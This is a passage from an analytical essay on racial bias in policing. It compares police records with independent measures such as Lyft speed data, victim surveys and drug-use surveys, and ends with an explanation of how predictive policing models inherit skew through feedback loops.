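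Comparing attackers of different races makes this a test of racial threat. Grief, anger and fear of another shooting could follow any killing of an officer, but force rose only when the suspect was Black, and only against Black people. Officers seem to have treated Black pedestrians in general as a threat because of what a few Black suspects had done. Legewie suggests deliberate retaliation and implicit stereotypes as possible explanations, but the stop records cannot show which it was.

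A manhunt could produce a similar pattern. Police looking for an armed Black suspect might stop people who fit the description and handle them roughly until they caught someone, perhaps a few days later. A hunt for a white or Hispanic suspect should then have raised force against those groups, and it did not. But there was only one attack by a suspect from each of those groups, so quick arrests would be enough to explain the difference.

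*Peer Effects in Police Use of Force*, by Holz, Rivera and Ba, avoids the problem of the manhunt by looking at Chicago officers in other parts of the city. The city's police department draws recruits into academy classes by lottery. When a suspect injured an officer, Holz, Rivera and Ba compared the officer's former classmates who now worked in different districts with colleagues in those districts who had no injured classmate. The former classmates were 7 percent more likely to use force in the following week. Officers use force in only about 1.8 percent of weeks, so among 1,000 officers with a newly injured classmate, about 19 would use force that week instead of 18. The effect disappeared within two weeks. It was about twice as large when the injured classmate was of the officer's own race, and there was no effect when the suspect had probably not caused the injury.

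The increase was statistically significant only for force against minority suspects. Holz and colleagues advise caution about this difference, because about 81 percent of uses of force involved Black suspects and there may be too few cases with white suspects to show a change. The complaints are more informative. In the week after a classmate's injury, complaints about improper searches or false arrests rose by 11 percent, and complaints that officers had failed to provide a service rose by 16 percent. Smith and Holmes expect this combination of harsh control and neglect from frightened officers.

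Fear may also lead officers to do less. Cho, Gonçalves and Weisburst (2023), in *The Impact of Fear on Police Behavior and Public Safety*, studied 135 incidents in which someone killed an officer, in 82 American police departments between 2000 and 2018, with about 1,500 other departments for comparison. Arrests fell by 9.5 percent in the month of the death and by roughly half as much in the next month. Accidental deaths, mostly in car crashes, did not reduce arrests, so mourning and the loss of one officer's work do not explain the fall. The percentage declines in arrests did not differ detectably by race, and killings by police did not detectably rise in the first month.

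These results are compatible with Legewie's. Officers may make fewer arrests and still be rougher with the people they stop, and a count of killings does not include pushing someone against a wall. Cho and colleagues also used monthly figures, which would shrink a ten-day increase to about a third of its size. They compared incidents by the dead officer's race and sex but not by the killer's race, which was the factor that mattered in New York.

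Still, it is uncertain whether police respond to threat with more or less enforcement. Using 911 data from one large American city, Sloan and Kyriazis found in *Does Violence on the Job Change Police Behavior?* that unprovoked ambushes on police reduced arrests by 8 percent for at least three years, with no change in the use of force. Threat theorists expect fear to produce more control, but an officer who is afraid of a neighbourhood might instead stay in the car. In arrest data, that would look the same as benign neglect.

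The national study is also good evidence that records can change when offending has not. Cho and colleagues collected emergency call records from 56 cities. After an officer's death, the public phoned the police as often as before, and officers were just as likely to write a crime report after a call. Over the same two months, the average affected city made about 22 fewer arrests for drug possession and 9 fewer for selling drugs. Because police mostly record drug crime by making arrests, the city's official figures would show less drug crime.

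Calls to the police are a poor guide to drug dealing, and dealers might keep out of sight after an officer is killed. But few people seem to notice these deaths. Google searches for the officers' names were rare and brief compared with searches for civilians killed by police. Drug users who had not heard of a death seem unlikely to change their habits because of it.

### Campaign rallies

Some of what officers do after an attack on police may be sensible caution, but a political speech does not make drivers more dangerous. In *Inflammatory Political Campaigns and Racial Bias in Policing*, Grosjean, Masera and Yousaf (2023) examined 35 million traffic stops around the rallies Donald Trump held during his 2015–2016 presidential campaign. The probability that a stopped driver was Black rose by 5.74 percent after a rally and remained higher for up to 60 days.

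The 5.74 percent increase is relative. *Black drivers were more likely to be stopped by police* (Grosjean, Masera and Yousaf, 2022), a summary of the research, puts the rise over the first 30 days at 1.1 percentage points, which implies a starting point of about 19 percent (1.1 ÷ 0.0574 = 19.2). This means that about 192 of every 1,000 drivers stopped were Black before a rally and about 203 were Black after it. *Police stops of Black drivers increase following Trump rallies, new study suggests* (ProMarket, 2020) gives an early estimate, from a smaller set of 12 million stops, of nearly 30,000 extra stops of Black people in the month after the rallies, or about 210 for each county that hosted one.

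The design compares the change in counties after a Trump rally with the change in other counties over the same days, and allows each county its own trend. Counties that held rallies showed no sign of a change beforehand. Rallies by Hillary Clinton, Trump's Democratic opponent, and Ted Cruz, his main Republican rival, made no difference, so crowds and road closures are unlikely to be the cause.

The main rival explanation is that driving changed. If more Black drivers had been on the road, or if they had driven worse, they should also have made up a larger share of drivers in collisions and of those caught by speed radar, where officers have less choice about whom to deal with. Grosjean and colleagues found no such change, and none in data on crashes and road deaths. The increase came from stops in which an officer could have let the driver go, and there was no effect for offences that automatically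 lead to a stop.

A change in record-keeping is harder to exclude. Officers might have stopped the same people as before but begun to record as Black some drivers they would earlier have recorded as white. Grosjean, Masera and Yousaf (2021) reject this in an earlier draft, *Whistle the Racist Dogs*, because they found no matching fall in the white share of stops. But they also found no fall in the Hispanic or Asian share, and no change in the number of stops. The shares must add up to 100 percent, so other groups' shares must have fallen by about one point in total to offset the rise in the Black share. A fall spread over several groups would be too small to detect in any of them, but a fall in the white share alone could also have been too small to detect.

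The effect was on Black drivers, and stops of Hispanic drivers did not increase, which is odd because Trump's campaign speeches openly attacked Mexican migrants and Muslims. Grosjean and colleagues explain this as a dog whistle, coded language that some listeners hear as being about a group the speaker has not named.

To test the idea, the draft re-analyses an online experiment that other researchers ran during the 2016 campaign. Some participants read Trump's claim that Mexican migrants were bringing drugs and crime and were rapists, while others read statements by other politicians. Among participants who were already more prejudiced than average against Black people, reading Trump's words strengthened the belief that Black people are violent. It did not strengthen their belief that Black people are lazy or unintelligent, or worsen their views of other groups. The other politicians' statements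 had no effect, even those about immigration.

This fits Blalock's symbolic threat, in which white people come to link a minority with crime. However, the experiment was designed to study attitudes to Latinos, and an effect could have appeared in many combinations of group, trait and level of prejudice. It is encouraging that one appeared where predicted, but the prediction would be more convincing if a new experiment confirmed it.

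The rallies' effect in the police data was also concentrated among certain officers and counties. Grosjean and colleagues estimated each officer's bias before a rally by comparing how the officer ticketed Black and white drivers. Their draft reports no effect on officers with average bias and a large one on the most biased, especially after speeches with more racial content. The effect was also larger in counties that had more enslaved people in 1860, more lynchings, or more racial resentment in recent surveys. It did not vary with income, education or party vote.

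According to the draft, the rallies may have either deepened prejudice or made officers feel freer to act on what they already believed. Which of these happened hardly affects the accuracy of police records, but it matters for group threat theory, because officers could feel freer to stop more Black drivers without feeling more threatened by them than before.

### A new sheriff

A new chief may also change how officers police, since officers take orders from their chief. *Political Party Affiliation of Leaders and Traffic Stop Policing* (Chen, 2025) studied this in North Carolina, where each county elects a sheriff who runs as a party's candidate and whose deputies patrol mainly outside the towns. It compared 15 elections in which the office passed from a Democrat to a Republican with 47 in which it stayed Democratic.

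In the year after the election, the share of Black drivers among those stopped rose by 3.8 percentage points more where a Republican took over, a relative rise of 15.7 percent from a starting share of 24 percent. Chen uses town police, whose chiefs are appointed, as a placebo test. In the same counties, the estimated change in their stops was less than a tenth as large. Neither the number of crashes nor the share involving Black drivers changed. Crashes are a crude measure of driving, and GPS records of speed would be better. But a change in who was on the road or how they drove should also have affected stops by town police.

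New Republican sheriffs moved deputies away from safety stops, which are for speeding and other dangerous driving, and towards stops for things like broken lights and expired registrations, which can serve as pretexts. Safety stops fell by 9.1 points as a share of all stops. Black drivers make up 24 percent of safety stops and 28 percent of the rest, so this shift alone would raise their overall share by only about 0.4 points (0.091 × 4). Most of the increase in their share occurred within safety stops, where Black drivers became a larger proportion of those stopped. Deputies also searched Black drivers more often after safety stops, by 3.2 points, but did not find significantly more contraband per stop.

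Some of the change came from new staff. Deputies who joined the patrols were 4.2 points more likely to stop Black drivers than those who left. But deputies who worked under both sheriffs also raised the Black share of their own stops by 3.7 points, and many changed by a moderate amount. So many deputies are unlikely to have come to fear Black drivers at the same moment. It seems more plausible that they were following instructions or guessing what the new sheriff wanted. Chen's result is consistent with Stelter and colleagues' suggestion that a department might produce biased records whatever its officers' attitudes.

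How the deputies carried out the change is unclear. Chen found no sign that they had moved to different neighbourhoods or hours, but about 60 percent of the stop records list only the county as the location, so Chen could have missed a change in patrol routes.

The connection to threat is less direct, because Chen did not measure what sheriffs, deputies or voters felt. Voters might have elected a Republican because they had come to feel threatened, which would link public fear to police practice. Or they might have voted on taxes or the state of the jail, with the change in traffic enforcement as a side effect. Close elections offer a partial test, because the public mood is much the same whichever candidate narrowly wins. When Chen kept only close elections, the estimate was 3.1 points, but there were too few elections to distinguish it from zero. Chen also cites Thompson (2020), which found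 that a sheriff's party made no difference to cooperation with federal requests to hold unauthorised immigrants, so party does not affect everything a sheriff does.

The effect was similar in the second year, though less certain, and had disappeared by the third. Chen suggests that sheriffs may adjust as the next election approaches and that drivers may learn to avoid the new patrols. If drivers did adapt, the later figures reflect their behaviour as well as that of deputies.

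### What the changes amount to over a year

Most of these effects are small when spread over a year's records. If a rally raises the Black share of stops by 1.1 points for the full 60 days, it raises the annual figure by about 0.2 points (1.1 × 60 ÷ 365). Cho and colleagues estimate that a killing reduces arrests in the average affected city by 134 over two months. Their figures imply that such a city makes about 970 arrests a month, so the reduction is a little over 1 percent of the year's total. A new sheriff has a much greater effect, because the change lasts a year or more.

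Yet Grosjean and colleagues estimate that Black drivers in the rally counties were stopped at about twice their share of the population before any rally took place. An increase of 5.74 percent raises that ratio from 2 to about 2.1. The rallies therefore cannot explain the original disparity, which may reflect lasting threat, differences in driving or the weakness of population as a benchmark.

Natural experiments cannot answer that larger question, because they measure the effects of change. If officers in a city have regarded its Black residents as dangerous for fifty years, researchers have no earlier period to compare with, and difference-in-differences removes the effect of that belief along with everything else that stays the same. Evidence that officers react to a speech or a shooting makes it more plausible that a permanent sense of threat affects them too. To find out how much, researchers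 need a measure of offending that does not come from the police.

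## Police records compared with independent measurements

Researchers have compared police records with independent measurements of the same kinds of conduct, such as phone data on driving speeds, victims' descriptions of their attackers in surveys, and drug users' answers to anonymous questionnaires. These comparisons usually cannot show why the two sources differ, because fear of a minority, old patrol habits and careless paperwork could all have the same effect. Whatever its cause, the error carries over into any use of the records, including models trained on them, and its size varies greatly from one offence to another.

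### Speeding tickets in Florida

Speeding tickets, like drug arrests, depend on officers choosing to act, because people don't call the police about ordinary speeding. But speeding, unlike drug possession, can be measured by a machine. Drivers for Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, must run an app that reports their location while they work. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) uses these reports to follow 222,838 drivers in Florida. The researchers calculated each car's speed from the distance it covered in ten seconds and matched its position to the road and the speed limit there. Their analysis uses 19,356,683 of these location readings, known as pings.

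They then used licence numbers and times to link the drivers to state records of speeding citations. To find the ping that prompted each citation, they searched the minutes before the stop, preferring a ping on a road with the speed limit the officer had recorded, then the fastest ping, then the one nearest in time.

The drivers' race was harder to establish. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), 45.7 percent of the drivers were registered voters, who state their race when they register in Florida. The team trained a model on those drivers to infer the race of the others from their photographs, names and home areas.

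Compared with white drivers going the same speed in the same place and at the same time, minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely to be cited and paid 23 to 34 percent more in fines. Averaged over all driving, the gap is small. The largest estimate amounts to one extra ticket in about 28 years of full-time driving, which implies a ticket about every nine years for a white driver and every seven for a minority driver. But that average includes the 85.3 percent of pings in which the driver was not speeding and the 11.3 percent in which the driver was only slightly over the limit, which police rarely punish. If the whole gap arises in the remaining 3.4 percent of pings, the gap in risk at those moments is about thirty times the average (1 ÷ 0.034).

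Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the likely cause is animus, meaning that some officers prefer to enforce the law against minorities. They reach this conclusion by eliminating statistical discrimination, in which officers would ticket one group more because its members crash more often or are more likely to speed again. The team found no detectable difference between white and minority drivers in either accidents or reoffending.

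The accident figures rule out a justified belief that minority drivers are dangerous, but officers can act on a false one. An officer who wrongly thinks Black drivers are dangerous would write the extra tickets without disliking them, and those figures would be the same. Blalock's symbolic threat is a belief of this kind. The finding therefore doesn't show whether officers acted from dislike or unfounded fear.

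Earlier research commonly found that minorities reoffend at higher rates. In an earlier summary by the same team, *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped*, List, Brandon and colleagues (2023) suggest that such figures reflect both how often people reoffend and how closely the police watch them. If so, a person's police record is skewed in the same direction as a single ticket.

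Officers also decide what speed to write on the ticket. *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (EconoFact, 2021), by Felipe Gonçalves and Steven Mello, reports that Florida Highway Patrol officers often write down a speed just below the point where the fine jumps, but do so less often for minority drivers. A white driver ticketed for going nine miles an hour over the limit may therefore have been driving faster than a Black driver with the same ticket. Researchers who compared the two by recorded speed would be comparing different conduct, a problem the Lyft data avoid.

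The study has limits. Its estimates are based on only about 1,400 citations, too few to say much about particular places or minority groups. Lyft drivers have good reason to drive carefully, and speed less than other people. The inferred race must sometimes be wrong, though random errors would mix the groups and shrink the measured gap. Since the outcome is a ticket, the data cannot show whether officers stopped minority drivers more often or let fewer of them off with a warning.

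### Where officers spend their time

By holding place and time constant, Aggarwal and colleagues leave out the effect of deployment.

Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, measured how deployment skews speeding enforcement in ten American cities. A telematics company, which collects speed and location data from vehicles, supplied figures on about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers. For each police beat, the data gave the proportion of driving time that people spent at least 15 kilometres an hour over the limit. This proportion had almost no relation to the racial make-up of the beat (a correlation of 0.04). Cai and colleagues then compared it with nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding, using a model of this form:

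expected stops = driving time × exp(*b* × non-white share + *c* × speeding + city and year effects)

Each city has its own *b*, and the average is 0.34. After adjustment for how people drive, a beat where 75 percent of residents are non-white therefore has about 19 percent more speeding stops than one where 25 percent are (exp(0.34 × 0.5) = 1.19). Without that adjustment, the difference is 33 percent.

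The average combines opposite patterns. In Mesa, Arizona, *b* is 2.16, so the mostly non-white beat has nearly three times as many stops as the mostly white one. In Houston *b* is −1.18, and the mostly non-white beat has just over half as many. White residents of both cities presumably know the same stereotypes, so a general fear of minorities is a poor explanation for speeding patrols. A simpler explanation is that police concentrate on a few spots. In each of the ten cities, areas with a tenth of the residents contained between 56 and 76 percent of the speeding stops. Because the cities are segregated, where police choose to patrol largely determines who gets stopped.

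Including stops for other reasons, such as broken tail lights, makes the pattern more consistent. All ten cities then had more stops in less white beats, and on average a beat that was 75 percent non-white had nearly twice as many stops as one that was 25 percent non-white. However, this comparison does not adjust for conduct, because phone data do not show broken tail lights, and poorer neighbourhoods have older cars.

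The speeding estimates also have two weaknesses. The driving data come from 2019 and early 2020, but some of the police data are older, and those for Mesa end in 2016. Cai and colleagues assumed that the amount of driving in a beat is proportional to its number of residents, so a beat with a busy through road would look over-policed.

Phone location data can also show where officers spend their time. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, M. Keith Chen and colleagues used anonymous location data to identify phones that probably belonged to police officers, based on their visits to police stations. They followed more than ten thousand phones across 21 of America's largest cities. Officers spent considerably more time in Black neighbourhoods, even after the study controlled for population density, social conditions and crime. Roughly half of the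 racial disparity in arrests was associated with this difference in police presence.

In the West Midlands study, deployment accounted for closer to a third of the over-searching of Black people, measured on a logarithmic scale (ln 1.37 ÷ ln 2.79 = 0.31). The two estimates concern different countries and different police actions, but both leave a large part of the disparity to what officers do once deployed.

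The phone data have an advantage over patrol areas inferred from incident logs because they do not depend on officers' paperwork. They still cannot show why officers were in a neighbourhood, since the control for crime misses crimes that residents never report. The disparity was smaller in cities with more supervisors of colour, but not in cities with more officers of colour. This fits the view that deployment depends on the people who draw up the patrol plan.

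### Violent crime in victims' own accounts

The best independent source on violence is the National Crime Victimization Survey. Its interviewers ask a large sample of American households about crimes they have suffered, reported to the police or not, and ask victims of violence to describe the offender. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck 2021), a federal statistical brief, compares these descriptions with the race of the people police arrested. The table covers rape, robbery and assault, and gives each group's percentage of the total.

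| | Share of US residents | Offenders, all incidents | Offenders, incidents reported to police | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60.4 | 52.2 | 48.3 | 45.9 |
| Black | 12.5 | 28.9 | 34.9 | 33.0 |
| Hispanic | 18.3 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 17.6 |

Black people's share of arrests for violence is 2.6 times their share of the population, but 0.95 times their share of the offenders whom victims described in incidents the police knew about. The second ratio is the same for white people. Nearly all of the apparent bias in these arrest records therefore comes from using the resident population as the benchmark.

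When unreported incidents are included, Black people's share of arrests was 1.14 times their share of offenders, and white people's share of arrests was 0.88 times theirs. Arrests were therefore about 1.3 times as frequent per Black offender as per white offender. This gap is absent from reported incidents, so it arose because victims and witnesses called the police more often when the offender was Black, not because of police decisions at the point of arrest. Some of those calls may reflect fear of Black people, and others more serious incidents.

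For rape, robbery and aggravated assault alone, Black people made up 42.8 percent of offenders in reported incidents but 36.1 percent of those arrested. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the direction that benign neglect would produce. It was also consistent with the lower arrest rates for reported violence in heavily Black cities and in Baltimore's Black neighbourhoods.

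Hispanic people are the exception, making up 12 percent of offenders in reported serious violence but 21.4 percent of arrests. Part of the gap may exist because victims could not tell whether a lone offender was Hispanic in 9 percent of incidents. Police may also have arrested Hispanic people more readily. The comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed.

The survey has its own errors, since victims may misjudge an attacker's race or describe an unknown attacker as the kind of person they expected. But in two-thirds of the incidents the victim knew the offender or had seen them before, which limits this kind of error. Opposite errors in different places can also cancel out in national totals. For example, police in one city may arrest too many Black suspects while police in another ignore assaults on Black victims.

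More recent figures from the survey are similar. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen 2025) reports that victims described a Black offender in 27.7 percent of violent incidents and a white one in 46.9 percent. The offender's race was unknown in 19 percent of incidents, and the figures come from about half the usual sample because the agency was testing a new questionnaire on the rest. The survey also shows no sign that Black victims are less likely to report violence to the police, although opinion polls on trust would suggest that they are. In 2024, 51 percent of violent crimes against Black victims were reported to the police, compared with 48 percent of those against white victims. In 2023, the figures were 56 and 42 percent.

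### Drug use and drug arrests

Drug arrests differ from actual behavior far more. In a 2022 national school survey, cited in Drug Policy Facts' *Prevalence of Substance Use Among Young People in the US by Race/Ethnicity*, 22 percent of Black, 19 percent of white and 18 percent of Hispanic high school seniors had used an illicit drug in the past month. For drugs other than marijuana, the figure was 2 or 3 percent in every group. Yet the American Civil Liberties Union calculated in *A Tale of Two Countries* (2020) that police in 2018 were 3.64 times as likely to arrest a Black person as a white person for possessing marijuana.

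Some studies that checked survey answers about drug use against urine or hair samples found that Black respondents concealed their use more often than white respondents did. But if concealment alone explained the arrest gap, about 69 percent of Black pupils would have to be using drugs each month (19 × 3.64), three times as many as admit it. The survey also leaves out young people who dropped out of school, and pupils are not typical of the adults whom police arrest. Neither weakness seems large enough to explain a gap of that size.

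A better objection is that the risk of arrest depends on where and how people buy drugs, not only on whether they use them. Ramchand, Pacula and Iguchi found in 2006 that Black marijuana users were about twice as likely as white users to have bought the drug outdoors, and about three times as likely to have bought it from a stranger. Patrols can see outdoor sales more easily than indoor ones, so officers who ignored race would still arrest Black users at a higher rate. This is a reason not to attribute the whole gap in arrests to discrimination by officers, but it doesn't make arrest records a better guide to who uses drugs.

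Drug arrest records include only a small share of offenders. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025), police made about 782,000 drug arrests of adults in 2024. The federal health agency SAMHSA found that 16.7 percent of people, or about 48 million, had used an illicit drug in the past month. That is roughly one arrest a year for every 60 users. The survey counts marijuana as illicit even in states that have legalised it, so fewer people were breaking their own state's law. The number of arrests is also uncertain. Filter's *What the Latest Chaotic FBI Data Say About US Drug Arrests* reports that FBI figures gave four conflicting totals, from 822,000 to 1.8 million.

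Police catch a much larger proportion of violent offenders than of drug users. By Tapp and Coen's figures, victims or others reported about 60 percent of rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults in 2024. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) gives the clearance rate for violent crimes recorded by police in 2025 as 47.4 percent, and clearance usually means an arrest. Multiplying the two gives about 28 percent. This is a rough figure because the years and definitions do not match exactly, but it is more than fifteen times the proportion for drug users.

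Differences in how many offenders police catch, and in whether a victim tells them where to look, largely explain which records are most skewed. When police catch one offender in 60, the records mostly reflect where they looked. When they catch more than one in four, and a victim has directed them, they have much less discretion. Records of reported violence are therefore the least skewed between Black and white people, with arrests roughly proportional to offending. Speeding tickets in Florida are in the middle, with a gap of a quarter to a third, although that figure excludes the effect of where police are deployed and the others include it. Records of drug possession are the most skewed. Records of public-order offences such as loitering are probably similar to those for drugs, but there is no survey data on how often people loiter.

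### Records that change when policing changes

If police records measure conduct, they should change only when conduct does. In *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (2022), Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues tested how hiring more officers affects crime and arrests, using data on 242 American cities over 38 years. They used federal hiring grants, among other methods, to isolate increases in police numbers that were unrelated to local crime.

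Every ten to seventeen additional officers prevented about one homicide a year. Relative to population, the reduction was about twice as large for Black victims as for white victims. Larger forces made fewer arrests for serious crimes but more for low-level offences, such as drinking in public and possessing drugs. These extra low-level arrests fell disproportionately on Black residents.

A city that hired officers would therefore have had both fewer murders and more recorded disorder, much as New York's impact zones had fewer burglaries and more recorded weapons offences. The comparisons of police budgets lacked this evidence of what extra officers do. Officers hired for reasons other than fear would have the same effect on police records. The extra officers also saved Black lives, so a larger force is not simply a burden on Black residents.

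The number of police records can fall just as quickly. In Oakland, California, the police department worked with the Stanford psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt to add a question to the form that officers complete for each stop, asking whether the stop was based on specific intelligence. Officers made about 32,000 stops in the year before the change and about 19,000 in the year after. Stops of Black people fell by 43 percent, and crime continued to fall.

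Oakland was making other reforms at the time, so the question may not explain the whole drop in stops, and falling crime may have had other causes. Even so, Black residents' behaviour is unlikely to have changed enough in a year to explain a 43 percent fall in stops of Black people. Total stops fell by 41 percent, so the Black share of stops can hardly have changed. An auditor who looked only at that share would have missed the reform, and one who used the number of stops to measure public behaviour would have wrongly concluded that it had suddenly improved.

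National drug arrests have followed a similar course. The Council on Criminal Justice reports that the adult arrest rate for drug offences in 2024 was half its 2019 level, while arrest rates fell by 20 percent for violent crime and 18 percent for property crime. Drug use did not fall by half. SAMHSA put past-month use at 16.8 percent in 2023 and 16.7 percent in 2024. Marijuana legalisation explains part of the fall in arrests, and changes in enforcement explain much of the rest.

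Between 2020 and 2024 the arrest rate for all offences rose by 12 percent for Black adults and fell by 10 percent for white adults. Arrest counts cannot show whether these trends diverged because of changes in conduct or in policing. The federal government stopped publishing arrest rates by age, sex and race after 2020, which makes it harder to repeat comparisons like Beck's.

### People missing from stop records

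Most research on how officers behave during a stop relies on records of stops. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo argued in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020) that such studies can understate bias because officers decide who appears in the data. This selection bias can be strong enough to reverse a result.

Suppose officers encounter 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people. In each group, 100 people are doing something serious, and officers stop them all. Officers also stop 400 Black people and 100 white people for something minor. They use force in 20 percent of the serious stops for both groups, and in 5 percent of minor stops of Black people and 4 percent of minor stops of white people.

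| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| People encountered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious stops (uses of force) | 100 (20) | 100 (20) |
| Minor stops (uses of force) | 400 (20) | 100 (4) |
| Force per stop | 40 of 500 = 8% | 24 of 200 = 12% |
| Force per person encountered | 40 of 1,000 = 4% | 24 of 1,000 = 2.4% |

Officers appear gentler with Black people in the stop records, even though a Black person in this city is 1.67 times as likely as a white person to experience force. This is because officers make extra stops of Black people for trivial reasons, and these stops rarely lead to force, which lowers the share of Black people's recorded stops that involve force. Without the extra stops, the recorded rates for Black and white people would be closer, and Black people would be treated better.

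A researcher who knew which stops were serious could analyze serious and minor stops separately, and would find no racial gap in the use of force in serious stops and a small one (5 against 4 percent) in minor stops. These findings would be accurate but would miss most of the harm. Of the 16 extra uses of force against Black people, 12 occur because officers made 300 extra minor stops (300 × 0.04), and only 4 because they used force more readily once they had stopped someone (400 × 0.01).

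The dispute began with research by the economist Roland Fryer, who found that police in New York used lower-level force more often on Black and Hispanic people they had stopped. He found no racial difference in shootings in data from Houston. Knox and his co-authors re-analysed the New York records and concluded that the usual method severely understated the effect of race on the use of force.

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2022), Johann Gaebler, Cai and colleagues replied that researchers may legitimately ask a narrower question. A prosecutor, for example, sees only people whom the police have already arrested. Even if those arrests were biased, researchers can still ask whether the prosecutor treats Black and white arrestees alike, provided the case file contains everything relevant to the prosecutor's decision. This approach works better for studies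 of prosecutors than for studies of police, because a prosecutor decides largely from a written file, whereas an officer on the street sees far more than the stop form records.

Another reply, by Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2022), offers a way to repair the estimate. The ratio of risks per person encountered is the ratio within the stop records multiplied by the ratio of the chances of a stop:

(8% ÷ 12%) × (50% ÷ 20%) = 0.67 × 2.5 = 1.67

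The first ratio comes from police records. The second requires an outside estimate of how many people of each race officers encountered, which raises the benchmark problem again. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to New York's stops and also found that the uncorrected records could severely understate the racial disparity in the use of force.

The Lyft data show how much selection by police can matter in traffic records. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017), which covers several states, found that officers cited 72 percent of typical young white men stopped for speeding, compared with 75 percent of Black and 77 percent of Hispanic men. The rates for Black and Hispanic men are 4 and 7 percent higher in relative terms. Aggarwal and colleagues, whose data included drivers who were not stopped, found a difference of 24 to 33 percent. The places and methods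 differ, so selection may not explain all of the discrepancy. But List and colleagues describe how it could arise. If police stop minority drivers at any speed above the limit and white drivers only at the highest speeds, comparing stopped drivers means comparing ordinary speeders with reckless ones.

The same caution applies to the racial gap in frisks during New York stops. If officers stopped Black men on weaker grounds, the published estimates are likely too low.

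### Wrong races and false tickets

All these comparisons assume that the police recorded the driver's race correctly. In 2015 the Texas television station KXAN found that state troopers had recorded more than 1.9 million drivers with traditionally Hispanic surnames as white since 2010. The state then told its troopers to ask drivers for their race instead of guessing.

Recording Hispanic drivers as white makes bias against them harder to see. Suppose troopers stop 1,000 Hispanic and 1,000 white drivers, and search 60 of the Hispanic drivers and 30 of the white drivers. The true search rates are 6 and 3 percent. If troopers record 400 of the Hispanic drivers as white, including 24 of those they searched, the recorded search rate for Hispanic drivers is still 6 percent (36 of 600), but the rate for white drivers rises to 3.9 percent (54 of 1,400). The ratio between the two rates falls from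 2 to about 1.6, and Hispanic drivers appear to make up 30 percent of stops instead of half.

Some of the errors may have been deliberate. The economist Elizabeth Luh examined the Texas records and concluded that some troopers had misreported the race of minority drivers to hide bias in their searches. If a trooper searches a Hispanic driver, finds nothing and records the driver as white, the trooper's record looks fairer because the share of searches that find something rises for Hispanic drivers and falls for white drivers.

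Gera and Pierson (2025), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, tested for bias by comparing stops of the same driver at which officers had recorded different races. In data from Arizona, Colorado and Texas, 9 percent of drivers with more than one stop had different races recorded at different stops. The study examined 54,170 drivers whom officers had recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another. Officers were 0.4 percentage points more likely to search the same driver when they recorded the driver as Hispanic, a relative difference of about 24 percent given the average search rate of 1.7 percent.

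Comparing stops of the same driver removes the effect of everything that stays fixed about the person, such as a criminal record or a taste for fast cars. The difference persisted after controls for the county, the time and the officer. Officers might have decided on a driver's race only after the search, but for this to explain the difference, searching the car must have made them more inclined to label the driver Hispanic, which would also be a bias in the record. If Texas troopers tended to write "white" after a failed search, this would have lowered the estimate. The result applies only to people whom officers see as white on some days and Hispanic on others, so it does not cover Black drivers.

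Gera and Pierson also found that officers were more likely to record the same person as Hispanic in counties with more Hispanic residents. Recorded race thus depends partly on the local population, which is a problem for any study that relates the race of stopped drivers to that population. In a largely white county, officers will tend to undercount the Hispanic drivers they stop.

Some records describe stops that never took place. In Connecticut, state auditors compared the tickets troopers had reported to the state's racial profiling database with those in the court system's records. In 2023 they reported a high likelihood that at least 25,966 tickets from 2014 to 2021 were false. The false entries were more likely than genuine ones to list the driver as white. False entries for white drivers lower the recorded minority share of stops, so the state's annual checks for racial profiling had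 relied on figures that made its police look fairer. A later independent investigation attributed most of the mismatches to carelessness and found no evidence that troopers had meant to distort the racial figures.

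## What a predictive model learns from skewed records

A police department that trains a forecasting program on its own files passes any errors in those files on to the program. Perceived threat can create such errors when a chief sends more patrols to Northside, or when officers there act on conduct they would ignore in Southside. Either one raises Northside's count, and the department cannot tell from the files alone which one did. It knows where it sent its patrols and can adjust for that, but it cannot adjust for officers' choices without outside evidence of what people did.

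Errors from both points affect two kinds of program. Place-based prediction forecasts where police will record crime, usually to guide the next day's patrols. Person-based prediction estimates how likely someone is to offend or be arrested.

### Patrols that follow the records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents place-based prediction as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded crime, coloured by area. Every day the department draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends its one patrol to the matching area. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. An area with 60 percent of the recorded crimes therefore has a 60 percent chance of getting that day's patrol. Officers find crime at each area's true rate, so the model isolates the effect of where patrols are sent.

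Suppose Northside and Southside have equal amounts of crime, but the file starts with 6 crimes from Northside and 4 from Southside. The next recorded crime comes from Northside with probability 0.6, which gives Northside 7 of 11 records, or from Southside with probability 0.4, which leaves Northside with 6 of 11. Northside's expected share is then:

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 6.6/11 = 0.6

The same happens at every later step. If Northside has *a* of *n* records, its expected share after one more is (*a*/*n*) × (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 1) + (1 − *a*/*n*) × *a*/(*n* + 1), which simplifies to *a*/*n*. On average, Northside keeps 60 percent of the records and patrols, although half of the crime happens in Southside. Collecting more data does not help, because the patrols collect it in the same proportions as the existing records.

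The 60 percent is an average over many imaginary cities. In any one city, early chance pushes the share up or down before it settles. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, which here has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. Southside ends up with more records than Northside in about a quarter of these cities. A real department starts with many more records, so chance matters less. With 600 and 400 records at the start, the share would almost always stay within a few points of 60 percent, so the old imbalance would be close to permanent.

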